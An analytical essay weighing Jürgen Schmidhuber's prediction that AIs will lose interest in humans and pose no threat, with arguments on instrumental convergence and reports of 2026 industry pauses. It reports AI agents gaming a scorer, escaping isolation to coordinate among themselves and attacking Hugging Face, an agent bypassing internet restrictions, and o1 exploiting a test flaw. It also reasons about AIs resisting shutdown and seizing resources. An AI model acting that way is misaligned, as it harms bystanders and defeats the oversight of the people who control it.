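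It may be an especially poor guide for AIs. Schmidhuber expects them to have a great variety of utility functions, so two AIs may have less in common than two frogs. An AI that designs proteins and one that trades shares might have little to do with each other, but both would depend on the people who run their power stations. As long as people make the chips and keep the electricity on, AIs with almost any goal have a reason to pay attention to them. The own-kind argument becomes plausible only once machines can supply themselves, which they can't do yet.

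The argument also fits badly with his own theory of curiosity. In the 2008 paper, likeness explains what an observer finds beautiful. Schmidhuber suggests that many people prefer faces like their own because they see themselves in the mirror every day, so a similar face takes few bits to encode. But he adds that beautiful things are not necessarily interesting. Interest depends on how fast the observer's description of a thing is getting shorter, and a familiar kind of thing may leave little room for that. By this standard, an AI would find an exact copy of itself, with the same memories, beautiful but probably not very interesting.

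On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, Schmidhuber connected the two reasons. Once AIs understand life, he said, "the most interesting sources of information for them" will be others of their own kind. In this version, an AI would find other AIs interesting because they knew things it didn't and kept discovering more, whether or not they shared its goals or resembled it. A human who made discoveries at the same rate would be equally interesting, but Schmidhuber doesn't expect any human to do so.

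### AIs that learned in other ways

The curiosity formula applies to agents that receive a curiosity reward, and the language-model agents of 2026 mostly do not. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text that people wrote. The penalty for each word is in effect the number of bits needed to encode it. A word that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word that it gave 1/1,024 takes ten. Training adjusts the network to reduce this number, which makes the model a very good compressor of human culture. But no controller is rewarded with the bits saved for choosing what to read next. Schmidhuber said in 2008 that ordinary learning of this kind "just analyzes and encodes the data but does not choose it".

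Developers then usually train the model to complete tasks or to give answers that people approve of. The rewards for this are external and don't fall when the model has learned all it can about its users, so a system rewarded for pleasing people has a reason to attend to them for as long as the reward lasts. The theory of curiosity can't predict when such a system would lose interest in humans.

The own-kind argument doesn't clearly apply to a language model either. The model runs on chips, like other AIs, but it learned its language and most of its knowledge from people. Schmidhuber's argument doesn't establish whether the hardware or the source of the knowledge matters, so it doesn't settle whether the model is more like a person or a chess program. If the model has also picked up the habits of the people who wrote its training text, those may include their preoccupation with one another.

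Schmidhuber answers that such systems won't be the ones that matter. In his 2024 talk in Spain, he contrasted AIs that "slavishly imitate" humans with AIs that set their own goals, and predicted that those without that freedom would never become as smart as those with it. So far the evidence is mostly against him. The leading systems of late 2026 began by imitating human text, and even OpenAI's automated research intern works on priorities that people set. Imitation may reach a limit that curiosity would overcome, but nobody has yet shown where it is.

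He also gives a more modest answer in the 2008 paper, which says that a sufficiently general problem solver would discover curiosity by itself, to the extent that curiosity helped it, and that the only reason for engineers to build it in is to save computing time. An AI that became curious in this way would study humans for as long as knowing about them served its other goals. In many cases it would still lose interest, but when it did so would depend on how useful humans were, not on how well it understood them.

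### How his statements fit together

Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will be intensely interested in humans at first but will later lose almost all of that interest. The Hindu took its headline from only the first part of this prediction, his remark that AIs will be "very interested in us". Later in the same answer, he says that in the long run they will move far away and have "very little, if anything, to do with humans". His remark in the BCG interview that AIs will be about as interested in humans as humans are in ants describes this later stage.

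The difference comes largely from which of his reasons he uses. In the BCG answer he uses only the own-kind argument, which has no early period of fascination. In The Hindu and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he starts with curiosity, so he describes two stages, in which AIs first want to understand life and their own origins in human civilisation and then turn to one another. The curiosity formula supports this order.

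Schmidhuber's argument doesn't specify how long the first stage would last. If human scientists needed 10,000 years to learn everything they could from existing records, an AI working a million times faster would need less than four days. Studying living people would take longer, because they produce new data only as fast as they live. An AI studying how childhood affects old age would have to follow people for about 80 years, though it wouldn't have to give them much attention during that time.

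The Scientific American essay instead describes a mixed population, in which some AIs remain fascinated with humans while most look to space. This is compatible with stages if different AIs reach the second stage at different times. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber says evolution seems to have left humanity with a certain percentage of extremely exploratory people among many who are more conservative. The same variety could arise among competing AIs.

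The minority of AIs that stayed interested in humans could still be very large. On the podcast, Schmidhuber speaks of trillions of different types of AIs. If there were a trillion individual AIs and only one in a thousand stayed interested, that would be a billion AIs, or one for every eight people alive today. People could then receive more attention than they do now, even if most AIs ignored them.

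However, copying might make the AI population less mixed. Every human child has to learn about the world from the beginning, so old discoveries remain interesting to each generation. An AI could give its successors a finished compressor. They would start out knowing everything their predecessor had learned about humans, and would already find it boring.

In the 2024 talk, Schmidhuber puts more emphasis on AIs' interest in their origins. He expects the AI scientists of the future to be "super interested" in how they emerged from civilisation, but thinks that only specialists, the "AI historians", will care about the details. To the others, the 13,000 years between the first farmers and the first AIs will look like a single flash. This interest would do little for people alive at the time, because historians could study the AIs' origins in archives, a fixed set of data that can yield only a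 limited amount of reward. The first rule of his 2008 framework is to store all data and never discard any. An AI could follow it by keeping the records of human life without preserving humans themselves.

Schmidhuber gives the most reassuring version of his view in an interview with Tim Scarfe, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025). According to the programme's description, he expects superintelligent AI scientists to be fascinated by their origins and "motivated to protect life rather than harm it", though more interested in other AIs and in space. getAbstract's summary of the interview, *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025), attributes this benevolence to early systems and their fascination to the "partially understood data" in living things. On that reading, the statement applies to the first of his two stages.

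AIs would then stop protecting life when they stopped being fascinated by it. A curious AI would have a reason to preserve life as long as it could still learn from it, and might keep some in reserve afterwards in case it had missed a pattern. But each fruitless search would lower the reward it expected from looking further. The own-kind argument gives no reason for protection at any stage. To keep protecting people they no longer found interesting, AIs would need another motive, such as an external reward for keeping people safe. Someone would have to build that motive in while AIs still took their goals from humans.

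## Whether indifferent AIs would leave humans unharmed

Schmidhuber sees little need for a protective motive, because he thinks AIs would have no reason to do harm in the first place. When BCG asked him whether superintelligence might be dangerous, he answered with the own-kind argument. In the Deutsche Telekom interview he goes straight from AIs colonising the Milky Way to "I'm not worried at all", and adds that nobody else has reason to worry either. He leaves out the steps in between, but what he says on various occasions adds up to this argument:

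1. AIs will care mainly about other AIs.
2. Serious conflict arises between those who want the same things.
3. The things AIs want are in space.
4. AIs will not destroy what they ignore.
5. So humans will be safe.

For the claim that AIs will leave intact what they ignore, Schmidhuber relies mainly on an example.

### Ants

Schmidhuber told BCG that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. Popular science writers have often repeated the second claim, but Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, found little evidence for it. They collected 489 studies that had counted ants in leaf litter, traps and treetops, and scaled up the usable densities to the area of each type of habitat. They estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5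 million for every person. These ants contain about 12 million tons of carbon and humans about 60 million, so the ants weigh roughly a fifth as much.

Earlier estimates of global ant biomass ranged from 5 to 100 million tons. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, trace many of them to a single figure for the world's insects. Its author extrapolated that figure from southeastern England and trusted it only to within a factor of a hundred.

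The new figure could be too low, since it omits underground ants and those in northern forests. In one rainforest, sampling every layer of the canopy turned up 806 ants per square metre, while sampling from the ground turned up 40. The figure could also be too high, because ant specialists probably prefer to work in undisturbed places, where there are more ants. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, put the dry weight of soil ants alone at 10 to 50 million tons. About half of that is carbon, so even the top of the range is well under half the human total, though tree ants would add to it.

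Schmidhuber's "comparable" is therefore generous, but a more accurate number wouldn't help him much, because the weight of all ants today doesn't tell us how many there would be without people. *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* (University of Maryland, 2025) reports that 79 percent of the ant species found only in Fiji are in decline. The steepest losses came in the last few hundred years and coincided with European contact, global trade and modern farming. The researchers can't identify the exact cause, though one says the evidence points to human effects. If he is right, people did this damage while paying hardly any attention to the ants.

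Ants as a whole can survive such losses. They have more than 15,700 named species and subspecies and live almost everywhere outside the polar regions, so thousands of species would remain if Fiji lost all of its ants. Humans are one species on one planet, so they are more like a single Fijian ant species than like ants as a whole.

People also have reasons besides indifference to spare ants. Killing 20 quadrillion insects would be enormously expensive, and farms and forests need ants to turn over soil and spread seeds. An AI that didn't eat would not need fertile soil.

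The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers to readers' questions, in which he wrote that the real risk of AI is competence, not malice. His example was someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who could flood an anthill without hating ants. Both men are right about ants, since the species usually survives even when a dam destroys an anthill. They disagree about how large the AIs' projects will be and where the AIs will put them. Schmidhuber expects AIs to build almost everything far from Earth.

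### What protection would require

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the usual comparison with imagined memoirs by humans who are devoted to ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never develop science, so they can only watch when a disease destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on farms and release them next to ant colonies.

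In other memoirs, the humans are limited in what they may do. In some, they may only give the ants information, but nobody can explain infectious disease to an ant. In others, they may act only in ways an ant could recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use a drug against the fungus that is killing them. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and ends up debating whether ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

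Conitzer wants to show how hard it is to direct a superior intelligence, even one that is willing to serve. His examples also show that protecting a weaker species requires knowing what it depends on, noticing when it is in danger, and doing things it can't understand. Indifferent AIs would do none of this. Humans could handle natural dangers without such help, as they always have, but they might not be able to handle one that AIs had created by accident.

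In another of the memoirs, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and leave it untouched. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy only to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and the ageing Sun. Their expansion would look much like the one Schmidhuber predicts for AIs that have lost interest in humans. Expansion is compatible with both complete devotion and complete indifference, so it isn't by itself a reason not to worry.

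Conitzer acknowledges that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI, and that the gap in intelligence between AI and people may be much smaller than the one between people and ants. Unlike ants, people can also explain what they need, make offers and object. If AIs are willing to listen, this gives humans a better chance than the comparison with ants suggests.

### Different goals, same resources

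Beings with different goals can still want the same resources, just as a baker and a distiller can want the same grain. They may therefore have more to fight about than Schmidhuber's claim that people collaborate or compete because they share goals seems to suggest.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AIs with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea *instrumental convergence*. Hawking explained in his answers that an AI that survives and has more resources is more likely to achieve whatever else it wants, which can cause problems for humans whose resources it takes.

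Suppose one AI proves theorems, another designs proteins and a third composes music, and each gets twice as much done with twice the computing power. Their goals are unrelated, but all three need the same chips and electricity. A hospital needs the same electricity, so it competes with all three, even though none of their goals involves hospitals.

Schmidhuber can't easily reject this thesis, because his own forecast depends on it. He predicts that AIs with all sorts of goals will "march out to where the resources are" (Axios, *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert*, 2017). In his 2024 talk in Spain, he said they will need matter and energy to build more robots and bigger AIs. If nearly all AIs want matter and energy, whatever their goals, they also have a reason to want Earth's, unless it is too hard to collect.

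The thesis has limits. Resources are useful for most goals, but an AI that only had to win one game of chess would gain little from the resources of another planet. A biologist who questioned Hawking suggested that living things compete because evolution selected them for reproduction, and that AIs need not want to reproduce. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goal, but said it would probably seek resources anyway. Schmidhuber can't rely on the biologist's argument, because he expects AIs to evolve and compete.

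In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that some AIs would keep working toward their goals long after others had stopped. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that laziness is unstable, since a lazy AI might decide that building a tireless assistant was the easiest way to reach its goal.

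He supports this with a 2024 test of OpenAI's model o1. The model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 found a different weakness in the test system and used it to launch a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the answer. The incident is good evidence that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent, but o1 stopped once it had the answer, so it is little evidence of how many resources such an AI would want. Schmidhuber's position is harder to defend because he expects a large and varied population of AIs. Even if most were easily satisfied, one that wasn't could take the resources they left, unless the others stopped it.

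### How much of what AIs want is on Earth

Schmidhuber is more convincing when he says that the resources are in space, where nearly all of the Sun's light goes. Earth's rock is also hard to export, because lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 17 kilowatt-hours, while lifting it off a small asteroid takes almost no energy. A factory in the asteroid belt would have no reason to import iron from Earth as long as it had asteroids nearby.

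But Earth is a large source of matter. It has about 2,500 times the mass of the entire asteroid belt and makes up half the mass of the four inner planets. Self-replicating factories that had used up the belt would need an Earth's mass of material after just over eleven more doublings. Taking the planet apart completely would require about as much energy as the Sun emits in a week. AIs that had already dismantled Mercury to build solar collectors could collect that much energy, though they might prefer to start with Venus, which is uninhabited.

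According to *On Eating the Sun*, the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The essay cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a computer's maximum possible speed is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. AIs that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore try to extract matter from the Sun before travelling to other stars.

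Nobody knows whether removing mass from the Sun is practical. If it is, doing so could be disastrous for life on Earth, since a star with 10 percent less mass than the Sun is roughly a third dimmer. The AIs would be using resources in space, as Schmidhuber predicts, but humans would lose sunlight they depend on.

### The price of sunlight

AIs could deprive Earth of sunlight without taking any of the Sun's mass. If they surrounded the Sun with enough collectors to catch all its light, the collectors would warm up and give off heat. Earth would still get roughly as much heat as before, but as infrared radiation, which plants can't use to grow. To keep plants growing, the AIs would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

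Yudkowsky's essay responds to the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The claim comes mostly from advocates of faster AI development, but Schmidhuber reasons in a similar way. By leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, the AIs would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy. For Bernard Arnault, a French businessman whose fortune Yudkowsky puts at 170 billion dollars, the same share would be 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford to send that to a stranger who asked, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. Likewise, the size of the solar system wouldn't give the AIs a motive to leave the gap, even though they would lose little energy by doing so.

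Opponents can accept this and still disagree with him about what will happen. In the discussion below *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on the website LessWrong, one reader agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion for superintelligences that don't care about humans. The disagreement is then about whether AIs would care at all, because even very slight concern could be enough. Let *w* be the value an AI places on preserving life on Earth, as a share of the value it could get from all of the Sun's energy. If the value of energy rises in proportion to its amount, the AI will leave the gap when:

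w > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that valued life on Earth at one billionth of everything else it could do with the Sun would leave a gap in its solar collectors to let that light through. This would put it at little disadvantage, since a rival that filled the gap would gain less than a billionth more energy.

This is the best defence of Schmidhuber's conclusion, but it assumes that the AIs care a little about humans instead of being indifferent, and it leaves open what they would preserve. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would keep everyone alive if something wanted to. Even if growing food wasted 99 percent of the energy, people would need only about 1/2,000 of Earth's present sunlight. An AI that cared just enough to keep humans alive might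 feed them in sealed buildings and use the rest of the planet for something else. If it cared even less, it might keep only a few thousand people.

Humans could also try to trade for their sunlight. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries that make all their own hot dogs and buns need 26 and 50 hours of work. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they get the same food for 25 and 45 hours.

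The principle compares trade with having no contact, not with taking the other side's land. Suppose an AI could do ten units of work a year by covering a valley with solar panels, while the people who live there could offer it one unit a year to leave them alone. The AI would gain more by taking the valley. Yudkowsky compares this to the fate of horses after cars arrived, when their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay.

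People would have more bargaining power while AIs still needed them. They could offer chips and electricity now in return for sunlight later. But the AIs would have to keep the deal after humans had lost the power to enforce it. Other AIs might enforce it by refusing to deal with any AI that broke its promises. That is more likely among the many competing AIs Schmidhuber expects than under a single dominant one, but someone would still have to negotiate the deal before AIs stopped needing humans.

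### Before the AIs can leave

AIs will look for matter and energy on Earth first, even though most of both may be in space. Cities similarly draw on the nearest river because it is cheaper, although most of the world's water is in the oceans. Until an industry in space can supply itself, AIs will have to get their chips, rockets and power stations from Earth.

Suppose an AI-run industry on Earth uses 0.1 terawatts and doubles its consumption every year. After eight years it would use more energy than humanity does now, about 20 terawatts. After 18 years it would need roughly as much as all the sunlight that reaches dry land. Growth would probably slow before then, because mines, factories and power lines could not be expanded fast enough. But if growth is fast, a delay of only a few years in moving to space could greatly reduce how much of the Earth is left for people.

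Humans would be safest at the beginning of this process, while AIs still need them, and at the end, when AIs can live on asteroids and starlight and most of them may have no use for the Earth. In between, robots could run the mines and factories on Earth without human help, but AIs couldn't yet do without the planet. People would no longer be useful to the AIs but would still be using land and electricity that the AIs wanted.

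This dangerous period is hard to avoid if robots learn to run an industry on Earth before they can run one in the asteroid belt, which takes many of the same skills in a harsher place. Schmidhuber doesn't say how long it would last. During this time, people could also still switch AIs off or build rival ones. An AI would have a reason to prevent that whatever its goal, because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Schmidhuber's premise that conflict arises between those who want the same things would then be a reason to expect conflict between AIs and humans.

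The minority of AIs that remained fascinated with life would probably stay after the others left, and they would need energy and materials near what they were studying.

### Conflict among AIs

According to the episode notes for *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, Schmidhuber expects "intense competition and collaboration" among AIs. If he is right that the worst enemies are those with the most in common, AIs will have their most serious conflicts with each other.

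If AIs fought each other, their indifference to humans would not keep humans safe. An estimated eight million horses died in the First World War, although no army was hostile to horses. AIs that attacked each other's power supplies would also cut off hospitals and water pumps on the same grid.

Machines built for expansion into space could also be used as weapons. One of the 30-gram probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, travelling at half the speed of light, would have as much kinetic energy as a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb releases. A war fought with such machines between the asteroid belt and the Sun could harm Earth even if nobody aimed at it.

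More AIs also means more decisions that have to go well. If a thousand AIs were able to destroy life on Earth, and each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of never doing so, the chance that none of them did would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Their choices wouldn't be independent, since AIs could watch and restrain one another. They might agree to protect weaker parties, because any of them could one day be the weaker one. But such an agreement would protect humans only if the AIs decided to include them, which would require giving humans some thought.

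### An attack without hostility

In one well-documented case, AIs have already harmed an outsider that was not their rival. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had set up a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

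Many of the agents had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had found their answers. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

On this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it had information that would help them, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They did not need to dislike Hugging Face or compete with it. The attack is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since the information was only a means to a score.

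The agents also took a strong interest in each other, as Schmidhuber expects AIs to do. They often reacted with excitement when they discovered the shared message board, and one wrote "We've found other agents!" But this interest didn't protect anyone else. By working together, the agents did things none of them could have done alone, including much of the preparation for the attack.

METR's account of their motives has some weaknesses. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also lacked data on a small part of the relevant activity. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gives a personal view that the incident was "a major warning shot". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent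 root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks investigations of such incidents should answer, including whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Schmidhuber could reply that these agents were nothing like the superintelligences he has in mind. They were pursuing a score set by people in a badly designed test, and they damaged computer systems but killed no one. A more intelligent agent might have realised that the scorer made no such check or that an attack would get it shut down, or it might have hidden the attack better. We can't infer from the incident which of these a superintelligence would do, or how often it would harm people. But the incident is a counterexample to the general rule that AIs harm only their rivals, so Schmidhuber needs a separate reason to think the rule would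 hold for more capable AIs.

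## His answers to warnings of existential risk

Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will lose interest in humans, but this is only one of his answers to people who warn about AI. His other answers mostly concern the next few decades. He says that nobody can stop AI, that most of it serves human health and comfort, that hydrogen bombs are more dangerous, and that cheap computing will let everyone profit. Some of his earlier answers were less dismissive and conceded a good deal to the people he now disagrees with.

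### From "reasonable" to "harmless"

In 2011 an interviewer asked Schmidhuber by email how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity. His whole answer, in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, was "Low for the next few months." He was probably joking, since the question had no time limit, but a risk that is low for a few months can be high over a lifetime. For example, a risk of 0.1 percent a month adds up to about 26 percent over 25 years. Asked how AI compared with other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology, he guessed that its risks were "less predictable".

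In March 2015 Schmidhuber spent several days answering questions on Reddit. He wrote there that the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concerns about AI "seem reasonable", according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of prominent researchers who took the danger seriously. Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had recently drafted an open letter calling for research on making AI safe as well as powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) quotes the letter's central demand, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Russell had also written that very capable machines with the wrong values might cause "species-ending problems".

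He went further in the same session, guessing that there is "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans" if they are curious and pursue their own goals, according to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. He hoped there wouldn't be too many conflicts between their goals and ours, and finished by calling himself an optimist. Two years later, in the Deutsche Telekom interview, he wasn't worried at all. But in 2015 he also admitted he had no idea what the world would look like in 2035, and compared a person predicting humanity's future to a single neuron predicting what its brain will do.

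By 2023 he had become much more impatient. When the German newspaper FAZ asked him whether AI might cause human extinction, as well-known researchers and entrepreneurs had warned, he answered in *Verglichen mit der Wasserstoffbombe ist KI mehr als harmlos* that people should be far more afraid of hydrogen bombs. He added that some of the researchers suddenly repeating ancient arguments about AI were probably just looking for attention. Yet in another interview that June he conceded that there was no proof we would be safe forever. His opinion had changed less than his tone, since he still didn't claim that humans could keep control.

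Some of the arguments are indeed old. Alan Turing wrote that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Schmidhuber expects the same thing, so he can hardly object to the argument's age. As for motives, some observers suspect that AI companies issue warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, as Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff* reported in September 2026. But a self-serving warning can still be correct, and the suspicion fits a chief executive better than Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

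### Hydrogen bombs

Schmidhuber told the FAZ that there are still enough hydrogen bombs to wipe out civilisation within two hours, without any AI, and that today's AI is "more than harmless" by comparison. He made a similar comparison around 2021 in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Die Menschheit ist bloss Steigbügelhalter für etwas Grösseres*. His example of dangerous AI there was a cheap drone that learns to recognise your face, follows you to a picnic and drops rat poison in your tea. He said a nuclear weapon that can destroy a huge city is far more terrible.

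He is right about the drone, but the people he was answering were mainly worried about AIs that don't exist yet. In 1930, dynamite was much more dangerous than uranium. Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Superintelligence may still deserve serious attention even if nuclear weapons remain the greater danger. When two critics thought that nuclear war, the environment or our dependence on the internet mattered more than superintelligence, the philosopher David Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* that the world has enough people to think about several things at once. He wrote that if there is even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.

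The 2023 statement on extinction likewise called on governments to treat AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", not instead of them. These risks also affect each other, since an AI that could break into military computers or deceive their operators could make a nuclear war more likely.

### Health, comfort and cheap computing

Schmidhuber often says that AI makes human lives longer, healthier and easier. He repeated this in *The Father of Generative AI Without Turing Award* (2024), an interview with the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear, and predicted that the trend would accelerate. He has also argued that companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI that is good for people, presumably because people won't pay for AI that harms them.

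This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI does more harm than good today, but a weaker one to warnings about rare disasters. Nearly all flights take people to work, to their families or on holiday, but that doesn't tell us how often planes crash. Commercial pressure also works best when the customer is the one who gets hurt, and Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Marcel Salathé, a co-director of the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, complained afterwards in *KI-Experte hält Warnungen vor Auslöschung für Spekulation* that companies can send out hacking agents without being liable for the damage, though he otherwise sides with the sceptics there. Customers also have influence only over businesses that need their money, and AIs that supply themselves wouldn't need it.

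Schmidhuber answers fears about concentrated power by pointing to the falling price of computing. He told Jazzyear that AI becomes a hundred times cheaper per decade and that everybody will profit, "not just a few big companies". At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in ten years and $100,000 in twenty, which many small companies could afford.

But cheaper computing would also let the big companies buy more of it. A company with a thousand times its rival's budget can buy a thousand times as much computing power, whatever the price. Everyone would get access to better AI, but the gap between the largest AIs and everyone else's might not narrow. If a model that costs a billion dollars today can help someone make a biological weapon, its lower price in twenty years is also a reason to worry, because many more people could afford it.

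### The same tools for everyone

Schmidhuber responds to the danger of misuse by arguing that other people will have AI too. Readers of the 2011 interview had objected that anyone who found a workable recipe for self-improving AI shouldn't publish it. When a questioner on Reddit raised this in 2015, he asked whether it would be better if "some single guy" had the recipe to himself. He added that the biggest threat to humans will, as always, come from other humans.

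His question leaves out the possibilities between AI having one owner and everyone having it. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This gives defenders some time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, agrees with Schmidhuber that people will need AI to defend themselves against other AIs, according to Deutschlandfunk.

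How well AI can defend against attacks by other AI depends on whether defence is as fast as attack. A company can repair a software fault within hours of finding it, but responding to a new pathogen takes longer. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but the United States didn't authorise it until December. An AI that cut the two days to two minutes would barely have shortened the wait. Defenders would need faster trials and factories as well as an AI equal to the attacker's.

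Giving both sides the same technology also does little good if neither side can control it. If one company's AI escapes, another company's AI can help contain it only if that AI does what its owner wants.

### Whether anyone can stop it

In June 2023 Schmidhuber said that nobody could stop the development of AI, but that people could channel it in ways that were good for humans. He might have meant that no company will stop developing it, that governments can't make every company stop, or that someone will eventually build superintelligence whatever anyone does. The events of 2026 bear on these claims in different ways.

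Companies did stop parts of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

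On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

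These pauses show that a leading company can hold back a valuable product when it is frightened enough. But the pauses were limited. Between the August and September pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for its hacking ability. Each company set the terms of its own pauses and could decide when to end them. The pauses didn't bind competitors, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

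Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. Watson's *Wir müssen die KI-Entwicklung bremsen* (2026) reports his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of AIs might be able to take over the internet. He wanted a coordinated pause in the Western world to give researchers time to learn how AIs make decisions and how to prevent dangerous behaviour. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his appeal. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed to come down and, like Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators into his company. He also said OpenAI probably wouldn't go public in 2026, citing the debate as one reason.

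Governments could do more than companies, but they have their own reasons to continue developing AI. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to slow down automated AI development. According to Deutschlandfunk, President Trump replied that legal guardrails were possible, but that it was important for the United States to remain in the lead. In Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Sicherheitsvorfällen* (2026), the head of the German branch of the campaign group Pause AI suggests that Germany could put pressure on the Americans and delay AI by restricting the special mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss that are required to make AI chips.

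This suggestion bears on Schmidhuber's own forecast, because his date for superhuman AI depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. If restrictions on chips made each tenfold drop in price take ten years instead of five from 2026 onward, cheap networks as large as a human cortex would arrive in the late 2050s instead of the early 2040s. Germany couldn't stop AI forever, since existing chips would keep running and other countries would try to make their own mirrors. But most people who want a pause want it for the extra time.

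Schmidhuber's favourite comparison is with nuclear weapons, which governments couldn't abolish but did manage to restrict. More than eighty years after the first test, nine countries have them. AI is harder to restrict because people can copy software and because it makes money. But his claim that nobody can stop it is convincing only if he means that someone will eventually build superintelligence. That leaves open when this will happen, who will build it and what precautions they will take. Even if nobody could delay it, that wouldn't make it any safer.

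As of early October 2026, Schmidhuber does not appear to have replied publicly to that autumn's warnings. He took up his post at Sakana AI twelve days after Amodei's appeal. Salathé described the predictions of extinction as speculation and said that people are usually wrong about the future. Schmidhuber can't easily use this argument because his own forecasts extend billions of years further.

### Only survivors promote their values

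Schmidhuber's most serious reply to people who worry about AI is about competition. He made it in *Philosophers and Futurists, Catch Up!* (2012), a response to an article by Chalmers. Some researchers hoped to prove that an AI would be friendly to humans before switching it on. Schmidhuber thought that any attempt to ensure that *only* such AIs existed was doomed.

His reason, which he also gave in the 2011 interview, is that users will give their AIs many different goals, some of which will conflict with human goals. The laws of physics and the available resources will then determine which goals help their AIs multiply and dominate the rest. The survivors will decide in hindsight which values are good, "since only survivors promote their values".

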